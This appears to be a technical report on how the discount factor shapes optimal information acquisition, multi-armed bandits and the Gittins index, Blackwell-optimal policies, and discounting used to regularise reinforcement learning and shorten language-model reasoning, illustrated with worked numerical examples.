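In *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2022), the decision maker pays for information according to how much it reveals and chooses how precise to make it. The best signal arrives at a random time, confirms what the decision maker already thought and is precise enough to act on at once. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) finds that always pursuing the evidence most likely to settle the matter next is best for every convex weight on time, but not for concave ones.

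This advice assumes that the decision maker can act as soon as the evidence arrives and faces no deadline. *Information Acquisition and the Timing of Actions* notes that attitudes to uncertain dates matter most when people control the timing. Chen and Zhong report that Georgiadis-Harris (2023) found something close to steady accumulation to be best when an outside event sets the date at random. A deadline can favour either strategy. In Zhong's example, the steady method always meets a deadline at 1.1 units of time, while the decisive search meets it 67% of the time. With a deadline at 0.5, the steady method always fails and the search succeeds 39% of the time.

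The other assumption is that people discount at a constant rate and care about nothing else. Chen and Zhong cite experiments in which people were often averse to uncertain dates. It may also be reasonable for a research team to prefer a predictable project if other people's plans depend on when it finishes.

### Ranking flows of information

The buyer and the shopper each acted once, but a trader or a doctor may make the same kind of decision at every step, using each piece of information from the moment it arrives. Someone in that position may have to choose between a quick but unreliable source and a slow but accurate one.

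*Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2023) gives an example with two periods and two possible states of the world. A person makes a decision in each period, and the periods have equal weight. The early source provides a signal in period 1 that is right with probability 7/12, and nothing in period 2. The late source provides nothing in period 1 and reveals the true state in period 2. Renou and Venel show that the late source is better whatever the decision is.

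The method combines the two periods into one. Half the total weight falls on period 2, so the late source is equivalent to a single signal that reveals the truth with probability ½ and otherwise reveals nothing. Someone who received that signal could imitate the early source by reporting the truth when they had it, guessing when they didn't, and sometimes deliberately giving a wrong answer. Because the early source can be imitated in this way, it can't be better than the late one.

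With a discount factor γ, period 2 has a share γ/(1+γ) of the total weight. Someone who uses the late source, guessing in period 1 and reporting the truth in period 2, is right with weighted probability ½ + ½γ/(1+γ). This is at least 7/12, the early source's accuracy, if γ is at least 0.2. Above that value the late source is better for every decision, and below it the ranking depends on the decision. When γ = 0.1, for example, a person who earns 1 for each correct guess expects 0.64 from the early source and 0.6 from the late one. Someone who bets only when at least 90% sure gets nothing from the early source, because its signal never makes them that sure, so they prefer the late one.

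The same reasoning applies over an infinite horizon. Learning the truth n steps from now is better for every decision than getting a signal now that is right 60% of the time, provided γⁿ is at least 0.2. This allows a wait of up to 15 steps at γ = 0.9 and 160 steps at γ = 0.99.

In *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024) compare sources by the distribution of beliefs each could produce at each step, averaged over the steps using the discount weights. At a fixed discount factor, one source is better than another for every repeated decision if and only if its averaged distribution is more spread out around the same mean. Renou and Venel proved an equivalent condition in terms of imitation.

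If the weights are unknown and could follow any pattern, the condition has to hold for every pattern. Some patterns put almost all the weight on a single step, so a source is sure to be better only if it is at least as informative at every step. A late source is therefore never sure to be better than an early one that provides any information, even if the late one reveals the whole truth a step later.

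Sometimes γ doesn't affect which source of information is better. Renou and Venel studied pairs of sources that each give one yes-or-no signal in each of two periods, with each source's first signal at least as reliable as its second. Except in one narrow case, whether one source is better for every decision doesn't depend on how much weight period 2 has, as long as it has some. In the exception, the source with the better first signal is better for every decision only if the weight on period 2 isn't too large.

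Whitmeyer and Williams also found that people prefer uncertain arrival dates under weaker conditions when they are waiting for information they can reuse than when they are waiting for a prize. Suppose three steps have weights 3, 2 and 1. A prize has weight 2 if it arrives at step 2, and an average weight of 2 if it is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 3. Information is useful from its arrival onwards, so its total weight is 3 if it arrives at step 2. If it is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 3, its total weight is 6 or 1, an average of 3.5. This result only requires the weights to fall over time, and they needn't be convex.

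The basic rankings in both papers assume that the decision maker's actions don't affect the signals. Renou and Venel extend their ranking to evidence that depends on earlier decisions, as when a seller learns about demand only at the prices they have tried. To rank above another source, a source must then be better under every way that decisions could affect what the person observes, which is a much harder condition to meet.

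## Learning by trying: how patience pays for experiments

The buyer in the last section could test a batch before choosing, and the trader's signals arrived whatever the trader did. Often, though, the only way to learn about an option is to use it. A shop learns whether a higher price drives customers away by charging it, and doctors learn how well a drug works by giving it to patients. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. At each step, the player uses one of several options, or arms, with unknown payoffs and learns only about that one. The problem probably goes back to William Thompson, who posed it in 1933 for clinical trials.

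The player can always return to an option they have left, so no step is irreversible. But they learn nothing by waiting. To get information, they have to try an option that may be worse and give up the payoff from the one they would otherwise have chosen.

### One try that settles the question

Tannira and Bettencourt work through the simplest case. A safe option gives a reward of F at every step, with F between 0 and 1. A risky option is good with probability p. It gives a reward of 1 at every step if it is good and 0 at every step if it is bad, and trying it once is enough to learn which.

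If p is below F, the try costs F − p in expected payoff. With probability p, the player discovers a good option and gains 1 − F at every later step, and those later steps have a total weight of γ/(1−γ). The try is therefore worthwhile if

γ/(1−γ) × p(1−F) ≥ F − p

Solving this for F gives

F ≤ p/(1−γ+γp)

The right-hand side is the risky option's index, the sure payoff per step at which the player would be indifferent between the two options. The table shows this index for p = 0.1.

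| γ | Index | Expected payoff of a try | Premium for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Suppose someone can keep a sure 0.9 per step or try an option that has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 1 at every step and otherwise yields nothing. With γ = 0, they compare only the immediate payoffs and keep the 0.9. With γ = 0.99, they would try the option once and go back if it yields nothing. The trial loses 0.8 on average, but with probability 0.1 it leads to a gain of 0.1 at every later step. Those steps have a total discounted weight of 99, so the expected later gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 99 = 0.99, which exceeds the loss.

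The premium is the discounted value of the information from the try when the safe option's reward equals the index. At γ = 0.9, that is 9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.526), or 0.43. Tannira and Bettencourt describe the information as an asset that pays a dividend. If the safe option gives 0.5 per step, the try gives up an expected 0.4 now and adds an expected 0.05 at every later step, a return of 12.5% per step. The player should make the try if γ is at least 1/1.125, or about 0.889.

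The result is the same when the options can only bring losses. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, imagines someone who returns to camp each day either by crossing grass where there may be a snake or by making a long detour. Suppose the detour is a loss of 2, a bite is a loss of 10 and a safe crossing is no loss. If the person knows the daily chance of a bite, they should cross only if it is at most 20%. Suppose instead that either a snake lives in the grass and always bites or there is no snake, so one crossing shows which is true. At γ = 0.9, the person should cross if the chance of a snake is below 71%, and at γ = 0.99 if it is below 96%.

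In earlier sections, impatient people put off costs that they would face only when they stopped. The walker can't do this, because they must either take the detour or cross each day, so patience encourages experiments whether the outcomes are costs or rewards. If the bite were fatal, though, a patient walker would have more to lose by crossing, because they value the future more.

### The Gittins index

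With several uncertain options and noisy results, the player's situation includes their beliefs about every option. Ten options with a hundred possible beliefs each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to solve with the Bellman equation. The statistician John Gittins solved this bandit problem in the 1970s by showing that the player can consider each option separately. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story in which a researcher, asked how he would respond to news that someone had solved the problem, replies that it "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved."

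The Gittins index of an option is the sure payoff per step that would make the player indifferent between taking it forever and trying the option, with the freedom to switch to the sure payoff at any later time. Equivalently, it is the largest ratio of expected discounted payoff to expected discounted number of steps, both counted until stopping, that any rule for when to stop using the option can achieve. In the simple case with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the best rule is to stop after one try if the option is bad. The expected discounted payoff is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the expected discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the index is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, as shown in the table.

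The same is true when results are noisy. Suppose each option is a coin that pays 1 for heads, and the player thinks every probability of heads is equally likely, so the expected payoff of a flip is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the rule "flip until the first tail" has a ratio of 0.68, and the best rule, which takes a computer to find, has a ratio of 0.70. After one head and one tail, the expected payoff is still 0.5 but the index is 0.63, and after three of each it is 0.58. The index moves closer to the expected payoff because there is less left to learn.

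Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, avoid most of the computation by assuming that the player learns the true probability after a few tries. If one flip revealed the coin's true probability, the index λ would solve λ = ½ + γλ²/2, which gives 0.76 at γ = 0.9. The approximate index is always at least as high as the true index, because better information can't make the option less attractive.

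Gittins's theorem is that a policy is optimal if and only if it always uses an option with the highest index. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an intuitive proof. In the proof, an owner charges a fee for each use of an option. The fair fee is the highest at which a player who may stop at any time can break even, and it equals the index. The owner starts by charging the fair fee for every option. Whenever disappointing results push an option's fair fee below what the owner is charging, the owner cuts the fee to match and never raises it.

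The player can't expect to make a profit against this owner, so their expected discounted payoffs are at most their expected discounted fees. The two are equal if the player never leaves an option while its fair fee is above the actual fee, since leaving then would give up an expected profit. A policy is therefore optimal if it meets this condition and maximizes expected discounted fees. Each option's fee only falls, and earlier fees are discounted less, so the player pays the most by always choosing the option with the highest fee. Always using the option with the highest index does both.

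Patience can also change which option to try first. Suppose option A has a 0.5 chance of being good, in which case it gives a reward of 1 on every try, and option B has a 0.3 chance of being good, in which case it gives 1.5. A bad option always gives nothing, so one try reveals whether an option is good. A has the higher expected reward on the first try, 0.5 against 0.45. A also has the higher index when γ is below 0.4, but B does when γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9, the indices are 0.91 for A and 1.22 for B. A patient player tries B first because a good option can be used for many steps, while a failed try uses up only one.

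Looking only one step ahead can give the wrong order for experiments. In an example from Scully and Terenin, which has no discounting, a player can keep a prize of 10 or pay 1 to open a box. Box 1 holds 14 with probability ½, box 2 holds 18 with probability ⅕, and both are otherwise empty. The player may open both but can keep only one prize. If they could open only one box, box 1 would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But because they can open the other box after a failure, starting with box 2 is worth 11.4 and starting with box 1 is worth 11.3. Each box's index is the prize in hand at which opening it would have zero expected gain. The index is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2.

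### What the theorem requires

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, state that the Gittins index theorem assumes independent options, geometric discounting, and an infinite horizon. In Weber's proof, each option's fees must depend only on how often the player has used it. If the options were related, trying one would change the fair fees of the others. If the discount weights weren't geometric, the fair fee would depend on when the player started.

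A known deadline causes the same problem. In the simple case with T steps left and no discounting, the index is pT/(1+p(T−1)). For p = 0.1, the index is 0.53 with ten steps left, the same as at γ = 0.9, but it falls to 0.36 with five steps left and 0.1 with one. An option therefore loses its premium while the player is trying other options. If the process has a constant chance of ending at each step, the premium doesn't shrink this way, because the expected time left never changes.

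Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an example with two rounds and no discounting. The player's beliefs about each option's average payoff are normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1 for option 1 and mean m and variance ½ for option 2. Each try gives the average payoff plus random noise of variance 1. With two rounds left, the indices are about 0.195 for option 1 and m + 0.113 for option 2, so the index rule starts with option 2 if m is above 0.082. But the best policy starts with option 1 whenever m is below 0.116.

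If m is 0.1, the expected total is 0.318 when the player starts with option 2 and 0.335 when the player starts with option 1. Option 1 earns 0.1 less in the first round, but learning from it adds 0.117 more to the second round than learning from option 2 does. The index doesn't capture this because it compares each option with a sure payoff. Here, the alternative is another uncertain option, and the player doesn't have time to try both and then use the results. The loss from following the index is small, and in Lattimore's simulations with two options and short horizons, the index rule was almost indistinguishable from the best policy.

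### How high the index climbs

In the simple case the index can never exceed 1, the best the risky option could pay. If there is no ceiling on what an option might pay, the index keeps rising as γ approaches 1. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins*, worked out how fast it rises when the player's belief about the option's average payoff is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each try adds normally distributed noise:

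index = μ + Φ⁻¹(γ)σ + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

Here Φ⁻¹(γ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the belief puts probability γ on lower values. The index of a very patient player is therefore close to the γ-quantile of their belief. At γ = 0.99, they think there is only a 1% chance that the true payoff is higher than this quantile.

Russo also shows that Φ⁻¹(γ) approaches √(2 ln(1/(1−γ))) as γ approaches 1. The probability that a draw from a bell curve exceeds the mean by z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). A patient player who finds such a rare option can use it for about 1/(1−γ) steps, so the search roughly breaks even when e^(−z²/2) is about 1−γ. Solving for z gives the square root. Because the chance of a payoff falls so fast as the payoff rises, even a large increase in patience raises the index only a little. Doubling the quantile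 from 2.33 standard deviations requires raising the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 600,000.

The proof bounds the index above and below using two easier problems. For the upper bound, Russo assumes that one try reveals the option's true average. For the lower bound, he assumes that the player tries the option for a fixed number of steps and then either keeps it forever or gives it up. If the number of trial steps grows slowly enough with patience, the two bounds meet as γ approaches 1.

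They converge very slowly, however. The table gives each quantity in standard deviations above the mean. The last column is the exact index for a player who learns the true average from one try, and noise can only lower that index.

| γ | Effective horizon | γ-quantile | √(2 ln(1/(1−γ))) | Index if one try reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.28 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.33 | 3.03 | 1.72 |
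| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 2.44 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 5.26 | 4.12 |

Even with an effective horizon of a million steps, the quantile is 0.63 standard deviations too high. Russo's formula describes well how the index grows but is a poor way to calculate it for any ordinary discount factor.

The result also explains why a popular shortcut works. Many learning programs score each option by an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of its payoff, and pick the highest score. For a patient player, this is nearly the same as using the Gittins index. But Russo warns that such programs can explore wastefully when results are noisy compared with the time available, because their scores don't depend on the noise in future results. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation ten times that of the belief. A hundred tries would then only halve the variance of the belief, and at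 γ = 0.99, a hundred steps is the whole effective horizon. The true index is only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the 0.99 quantile of the belief is still 2.33 above it.

### Giving up on a good option

A player who follows the best policy can end up with the wrong option forever. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a shop that can charge one of a few prices and learns about demand only at the price it charges. Even if the shop always sets the best price given what it knows, it may never find out which price is best.

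In the simple case, the player makes a lasting mistake only by never trying a good option, because trying it teaches them everything about it. If the safe option pays 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the player ignores any risky option whose chance of being good is below 13%. They therefore have up to a 13% chance of passing up a good option and never finding out. This maximum falls to 1.5% at γ = 0.99 and 0.15% at γ = 0.999.

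When results are noisy, a player may also try a good option and then abandon it. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.1 per step. A good risky option gives a reward of 1 in one step out of five, at random, and a bad one never gives any. The player starts out believing that the risky option is equally likely to be good or bad. A single success proves that it is good, while each failure slightly lowers b, the player's estimate of the probability that it is good. Trying the risky option once more loses an average of 0.1 − 0.2b in immediate reward compared with the safe option. It also has a 0.2b chance of success, which would let the player earn 0.1 more on average at every later step. The player should give up when the immediate loss is larger than the expected discounted gain.

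| γ | Belief below which to give up | Failures in a row before giving up | Chance of giving up on a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 14 | 4.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 24 | 0.5% |

At γ = 0.9, after five failures, the player believes there is a 0.25 chance that the option yields twice as much as the safe one. Another try would give up 0.051 for a discounted gain of 0.044, so the player stops. Each tenfold increase in the effective horizon adds about ten tries and cuts the chance of wrongly abandoning the better option by a factor of roughly eight.

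These mistakes are always pessimistic, because a player who overrates an option keeps using it and the results correct their belief, while a player who underrates it stops using it and learns nothing more. De Lara proves this for the walker when the snake is there on some days and not on others, with an unknown probability. Under the best policy, the walker switches at most once, from crossing the grass to avoiding it, and only straight after a bite. De Lara also finds that walkers who stop overestimate how common unlikely snakes are, and he suggests that natural selection could have favoured such apparently irrational caution.

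The lasting mistakes matter more to someone who judges the outcome without discounting. Farias and Gutin measure regret, the difference between what the player would have earned by using the best option from the start and what they actually earned. They prove that for any fixed γ there are problems in which the index rule's regret grows in proportion to time. In the example at γ = 0.9, when the option is good, the player still settles on the worse alternative a third of the time, losing 0.1 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the average loss when the option is good is about 330. Few players with γ = 0.9 would care, since almost all of the loss falls far beyond their effective horizon of ten steps.

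Farias and Gutin's remedy is to raise γ over time, setting it to 1 − 1/t at step t. The player acts as if γ were 0.9 at step 10 and 0.999 at step 1,000, so their effective horizon always equals the time that has passed. The belief at which the player gives up on an option keeps falling, so they return to options they had dropped. If γ rises too fast, the player wastes time on bad options, and if it rises too slowly, they neglect good ones. Farias and Gutin proved that, for options with rewards of 1 or 0 and a player who starts with no opinion about them, regret under this schedule grows only with the logarithm of time, at the slowest possible rate. The proof uses the simplified index, in which the player learns the truth about an option after a few tries.

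Another remedy is to let the player learn about one option while using another. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) studies a player who chooses separately which project to invest in and which to investigate. An investor, for example, can research a company without buying its shares. If the player can devote even a little attention to a project they are not using, they end up with the best project in the long run, however impatient they are. Impatience therefore causes lasting mistakes only when the player has to use an option to learn about it.

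Lizzeri and colleagues find that this freedom is worth most at intermediate discount rates, because a very patient agent would have explored enough anyway and a very impatient one has little use for what they learn. It also changes which project to investigate. If one project is much more likely to succeed, the agent may do better to investigate the other, because news about it is more likely to change their choice. Since the value of investigating a project depends on the alternatives, the agent can't find the best policy with an index that scores each project separately.

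### Does patience lengthen the experiment?

In the table above, a more patient player accepted more failures before giving up. Quah and Strulovici prove that this holds for any number of independent risky options and one safe one. Their theorem about stopping covers the case with one risky option, because giving up means taking the safe payoff from then on. They extend it to several risky options with a result of the mathematician Peter Whittle, which shows that before settling for the safe option, a player tries each risky option exactly as many times as if it had been the only one.

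For example, suppose there are two independent options like the one in the table. A player with γ = 0.9 will accept five failures from each, so they settle for the safe option after ten failures. A player with γ = 0.99 settles for it after 28. Both players will probably alternate between the options, since each failure lowers the index of the one just tried, but the order doesn't affect how many failures they accept from either.

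The result concerns the number of tries, which matches the time spent only if the player makes one try per step. Quah and Strulovici point out that if people can choose how fast to experiment, a more patient person may finish sooner, as in their project with ten stages. For example, two farmers testing a new seed might each choose how many trial plots to plant a year. If every plot fails, a patient farmer who plants five plots a year and gives up after 14 failures will stop in the third year, while a less patient farmer who plants one plot a year and gives up after five failures will stop in the fifth. Planting more plots at once would change how many failures each farmer should accept, but the patient one can still gather more evidence in less time.

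## How far ahead to plan

In the last section, a player with γ = 0.9 gave up on a good option a third of the time. That mistake loses little reward over ten steps but a lot over ten thousand, so someone who cares mainly about long-run reward needs a higher γ, and how much higher depends on the problem.

Suppose an inspection costs 5 once and saves 0.1 at every later step. The savings are worth 0.1 × γ/(1−γ) today, which exceeds 5 only if γ is above 5/5.1, or about 0.98. A manager with γ = 0.97 would not pay for the inspection, although it repays its cost after 50 steps and goes on saving money forever. If the inspection saved only 0.01 per step, γ would have to be above 0.998.

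### Average cost

A manager can avoid choosing γ by comparing policies on their average cost, which is the limit, as n grows, of the expected total cost over the first n steps divided by n. For the bus engine, replacing worn engines has an average cost of 0.5 per period, and running them forever has an average cost of 0.8. Multiplying a policy's discounted total by 1−γ gives a weighted average of its costs, which approaches the average cost as γ approaches 1. For the replacement policy, starting with a good engine, this weighted average is 0.466 at γ = 0.9 and 0.497 at γ = 0.99.

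Long-run average cost gives no weight to one-time costs. An inspection that costs 5 adds 5/n to the average over n steps, which shrinks to zero as n grows, and the same is true of one that costs 5 million. A manager who minimizes average cost would therefore be indifferent between a useless inspection and none at all.

Inspecting in a thousand steps also gives the same average cost as inspecting now, although the delay loses 100 in savings. The manager therefore never has a reason to inspect today instead of tomorrow. If they put it off at every step, they never inspect, and their average cost is 0.1 higher than if they had inspected.

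### Blackwell-optimal policies

A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one, avoids these problems. When γ is above 0.98, the inspection has a positive net value that shrinks with delay, so the only Blackwell-optimal policy is to inspect at once. A useless inspection loses 5 at every γ, so a Blackwell-optimal policy never includes it.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) cites David Blackwell's 1962 proof that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which any policy that is optimal under discounting also has the best long-run average. The Blackwell discount factor is the lowest one above which the set of optimal policies stays the same. It is about 0.98 for the inspection and 0.61 for the bus engine.

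This threshold depends on the details of the problem. In the engine example, if running a worn engine costs w per period and replacing it costs 1.5, the Blackwell discount factor is 2(1.5−w)/(1.5+w).

| Cost per period of running a worn engine | Blackwell discount factor | Effective horizon (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.609 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 0.927 | 14 |
| 0.51 | 0.985 | 67 |
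| 0.501 | 0.9985 | 667 |

A manager who thinks a worn engine costs 0.55 a period when it costs 0.51 would underestimate the effective horizon they need by a factor of five. The mistake matters little here, because running worn engines costs only 0.01 a period more than replacing them. But the threshold for γ can also be high when the stakes are large. If the inspection's savings of 0.1 per step began only after 500 steps, γ would have to be above 0.9965, but the long-run saving per step would not change.

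When a decision maker is still learning, there may be no threshold. In the last section's example of a risky option with rare successes, the number of failures the player should accept keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the player's belief can take infinitely many values.

A manager who can't reach the threshold may still want to know how much worse they will do with a shorter horizon. Amit and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Sham Kakade that a lower γ reduces the long-run average less if the starting state soon stops affecting the system. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) compares the short-sighted policy with the one that is best at the Blackwell discount factor, and measures how differently the two move the system from state to state. The difference is zero once γ is above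 the threshold.

### Finding the threshold by trial

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses Blackwell's idea to shorten the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Models write in small pieces of text called tokens, each of which takes time and computing power. In ordinary training of this kind, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however long its reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward by γ once for each token of reasoning.

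If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful answers use L tokens of reasoning on average, its expected reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)L)

when γ is very close to 1. The success probability then dominates, and length only decides between policies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies, every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest average successful answer.

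Lowering γ can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model can reason for 200 tokens and be right 91% of the time, or for 100 tokens and be right 85% of the time. The longer reasoning has a higher expected discounted reward only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 85/91, so γ must be above about 0.9993. Nobody knows these success rates before training, so Ayoub and colleagues recommend searching for the lowest γ that doesn't reduce accuracy in training.

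They tried this on several small open models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average answer from Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 tokens to 170, and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Answers from Llama 3 8B fell from 125 tokens to 109, with accuracy of 80.9% before and 81.1% after. Results on harder problems were mixed. Phi-4's answers to a set of olympiad problems became a third shorter, but its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. The researchers chose each γ from values that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, so it isn't surprising that accuracy changed little overall. When they lowered γ further for another model, its answers kept getting shorter but its accuracy could fall.

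Discounting every token in the response, instead of only the reasoning tokens, lowered accuracy on the school problems by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because models sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed or cut digits from long numbers.

### Planning with a lower factor than the true one

So far in this report, a lower γ has only made long-run results worse. But machine-learning researchers often plan with a lower γ than the one they use to judge the results, and this sometimes improves the results because the planner usually has to estimate from limited data how the system behaves.

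Suppose the data suggest that an inspection costing 5 will save 0.1 at every later step, and the manager judges results at γ = 0.99. If the saving is real, the manager gains a net 4.9 from the inspection. If it is only a chance pattern in the data, the manager loses 5. Someone who plans at 0.99 and trusts the data always pays for the inspection. Someone who plans at 0.9 never does, because the apparent saving is then worth only 0.9. Planning at 0.9 is therefore better if fewer than about 51% of such apparent savings are real.

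Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained this as overfitting, in which a method fits the noise in its data along with the real pattern, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). A planner picks the policy that does best in the estimated model. The more policies that could come out best, the more likely it is that the chosen one did so because of errors in the data.

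Lowering γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal when the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Any policy that could be optimal at a low γ could also be optimal at a higher one, because a slower system can offset the higher γ. For example, if the system stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves as before, a planner with γ = 0.9 chooses the same policy as one with γ = 0.5 would in the original system. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

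From this, Jiang and colleagues derived a limit on how much a planner can lose. Let γₑ be the discount factor for judging results and γ the one for planning. With probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R × [1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² × √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of samples of each action in each state. The part in square brackets is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it shrinks as γ rises towards γₑ. The rest is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best planning factor therefore balances these two effects and rises as data accumulate.

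The formula is too loose to be useful for choosing γ. With ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, γₑ = 0.99 and 20 observations of each action in each state, its upper limit on the loss for γ = 0.9 is above 170 at 95% confidence, but no policy could lose more than 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged results at an evaluation discount factor of γₑ = 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs), with an agent acting at random for ten steps in each run. The best planning discount factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data in almost every problem. No fixed factor was best for every amount of data, but choosing γ by testing each value on held-out data came close to the best result at every size.

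These discount factors are probably lower than most real problems need. In the random problems, each action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states, so the effect of a choice soon faded and planning far ahead helped little. Earlier theory hadn't shown whether the number of candidate policies rises gradually with γ or jumps at some value. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it seems to rise gradually, so small changes in γ have small effects.

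Many learning programs never build a model. They keep an estimate of each state's discounted total and, after every step, move it towards the reward they received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Amit and colleagues proved that, for these programs, lowering γ has exactly the same effect as keeping the higher factor γₑ, rescaling the rewards and the size of each adjustment, and adding a penalty of

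(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × (estimate)²

With γₑ = 0.99, the penalty is the squared estimate multiplied by 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.49 at γ = 0.5. It pulls every estimate towards zero, so a few lucky results can't push one state's estimate far above the others.

In small grid problems, a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all states about equally and when the system moved slowly between states. Tests on simulated robots measured total reward without discounting. With 200,000 steps of experience, the best discount factors were around 0.99, and with less experience lower ones generally did better. The results varied widely between robots, and an ordinary penalty on large parameters sometimes worked as well or better.

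### What the lower factor assumes

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that lowering γ puts the protection against errors in the wrong places. They proved, for example, that if the true factor is 0.99, planning with 0.9 gives the same policy as planning with 0.99 and assuming that, with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 9%, the next state comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the current state and action. The planner's choice doesn't affect what follows in those 9% of cases, so the future counts for less when comparing actions.

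Adding imaginary observations to the data, all drawn from that fixed distribution, would give the same policy. Matching a planning factor of 0.9 takes one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 1,000 real observations would get 100 imaginary ones, and an action with 10 would get only 1. The correction is therefore smallest for the actions with the least data, where estimates are most likely to be wrong. Amit and colleagues had noticed that their penalty also has less effect on states that appear less often in the data.

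Adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action avoids this. Ten per action would make up 1% of the total for the well-studied action and half for the rarely tried one. Rathnam and colleagues found that this did better than a lower γ in all their test environments. They also derived a formula that sets how far to correct each action's estimates, based on how often the action appears in the data and how random its results are. Their version for programs that don't build a model worked less well than a single correction for all actions.

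Researchers in medicine, education and mobile health often plan with a low γ, or even γ = 0, when they have few data. At γ = 0, a phone app that decides when to send reminders ignores the possibility that people will tire of them. If the problem is scarce data, researchers can correct the estimates directly and still account for delayed effects that the data show clearly.

### When impatient agents earn more

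Errors in the model can also come from mistaken expectations. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated a patient agent and an impulsive one in three tasks that psychologists use to study impulsiveness. They gave both agents the same overly optimistic or overly pessimistic expectations about how the task worked, and neither agent could revise them.

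- **Waiting for a larger reward.** The agent takes a small reward now or waits for a larger one, which may be lost at any step of the delay. The discount factors are 0.99 and 0.6.
- **Guessing a colour.** An urn holds beads of two colours, and the agent pays 0.10 for each bead it draws before guessing which colour is in the majority. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 12. The factors are 0.99 and 0.55.
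- **Trying new options.** The agent repeatedly chooses among three options with unknown chances of a reward. From time to time, a new option replaces one of them. The factors are 0.99 and 0.65.

| Task | What both agents expected | What was true | Who earned more | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 55% chance of surviving each step | 99% | Patient | 3.7 |
| Waiting | 99% chance of surviving each step | 55% | Impulsive | 6.1 |
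| Guessing | 55% of beads in the majority colour | 75% | Patient | 2.9 |
| Guessing | 55% of beads in the majority colour | 54% | Impulsive | 0.6 |
| New options | 8% chance of a replacement per trial | 4% | Patient | 1.9 |
| New options | 8% chance of a replacement per trial | 20% | Impulsive | 6.8 |

In the waiting task, the impulsive agent won because its low discount factor offset its overestimate of the chance of surviving each step. When the true chance was 55%, a perfectly patient agent that knew this would have multiplied the later reward by 0.55 per step. The impulsive agent expected 99% and had a discount factor of 0.6, so it multiplied by about 0.59, which happened to be close to 0.55. The patient agent multiplied by 0.98 and chose to wait every time.

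In the guessing task, the patient agent paid for many more beads, which improved its guesses only slightly when the two colours were almost equally common. The impulsive agent had a small advantage. In the task with new options, the patient agent spent more time trying them, but many disappeared before it could use what it had learned. The two agents earned about the same when options were replaced as often as both expected.

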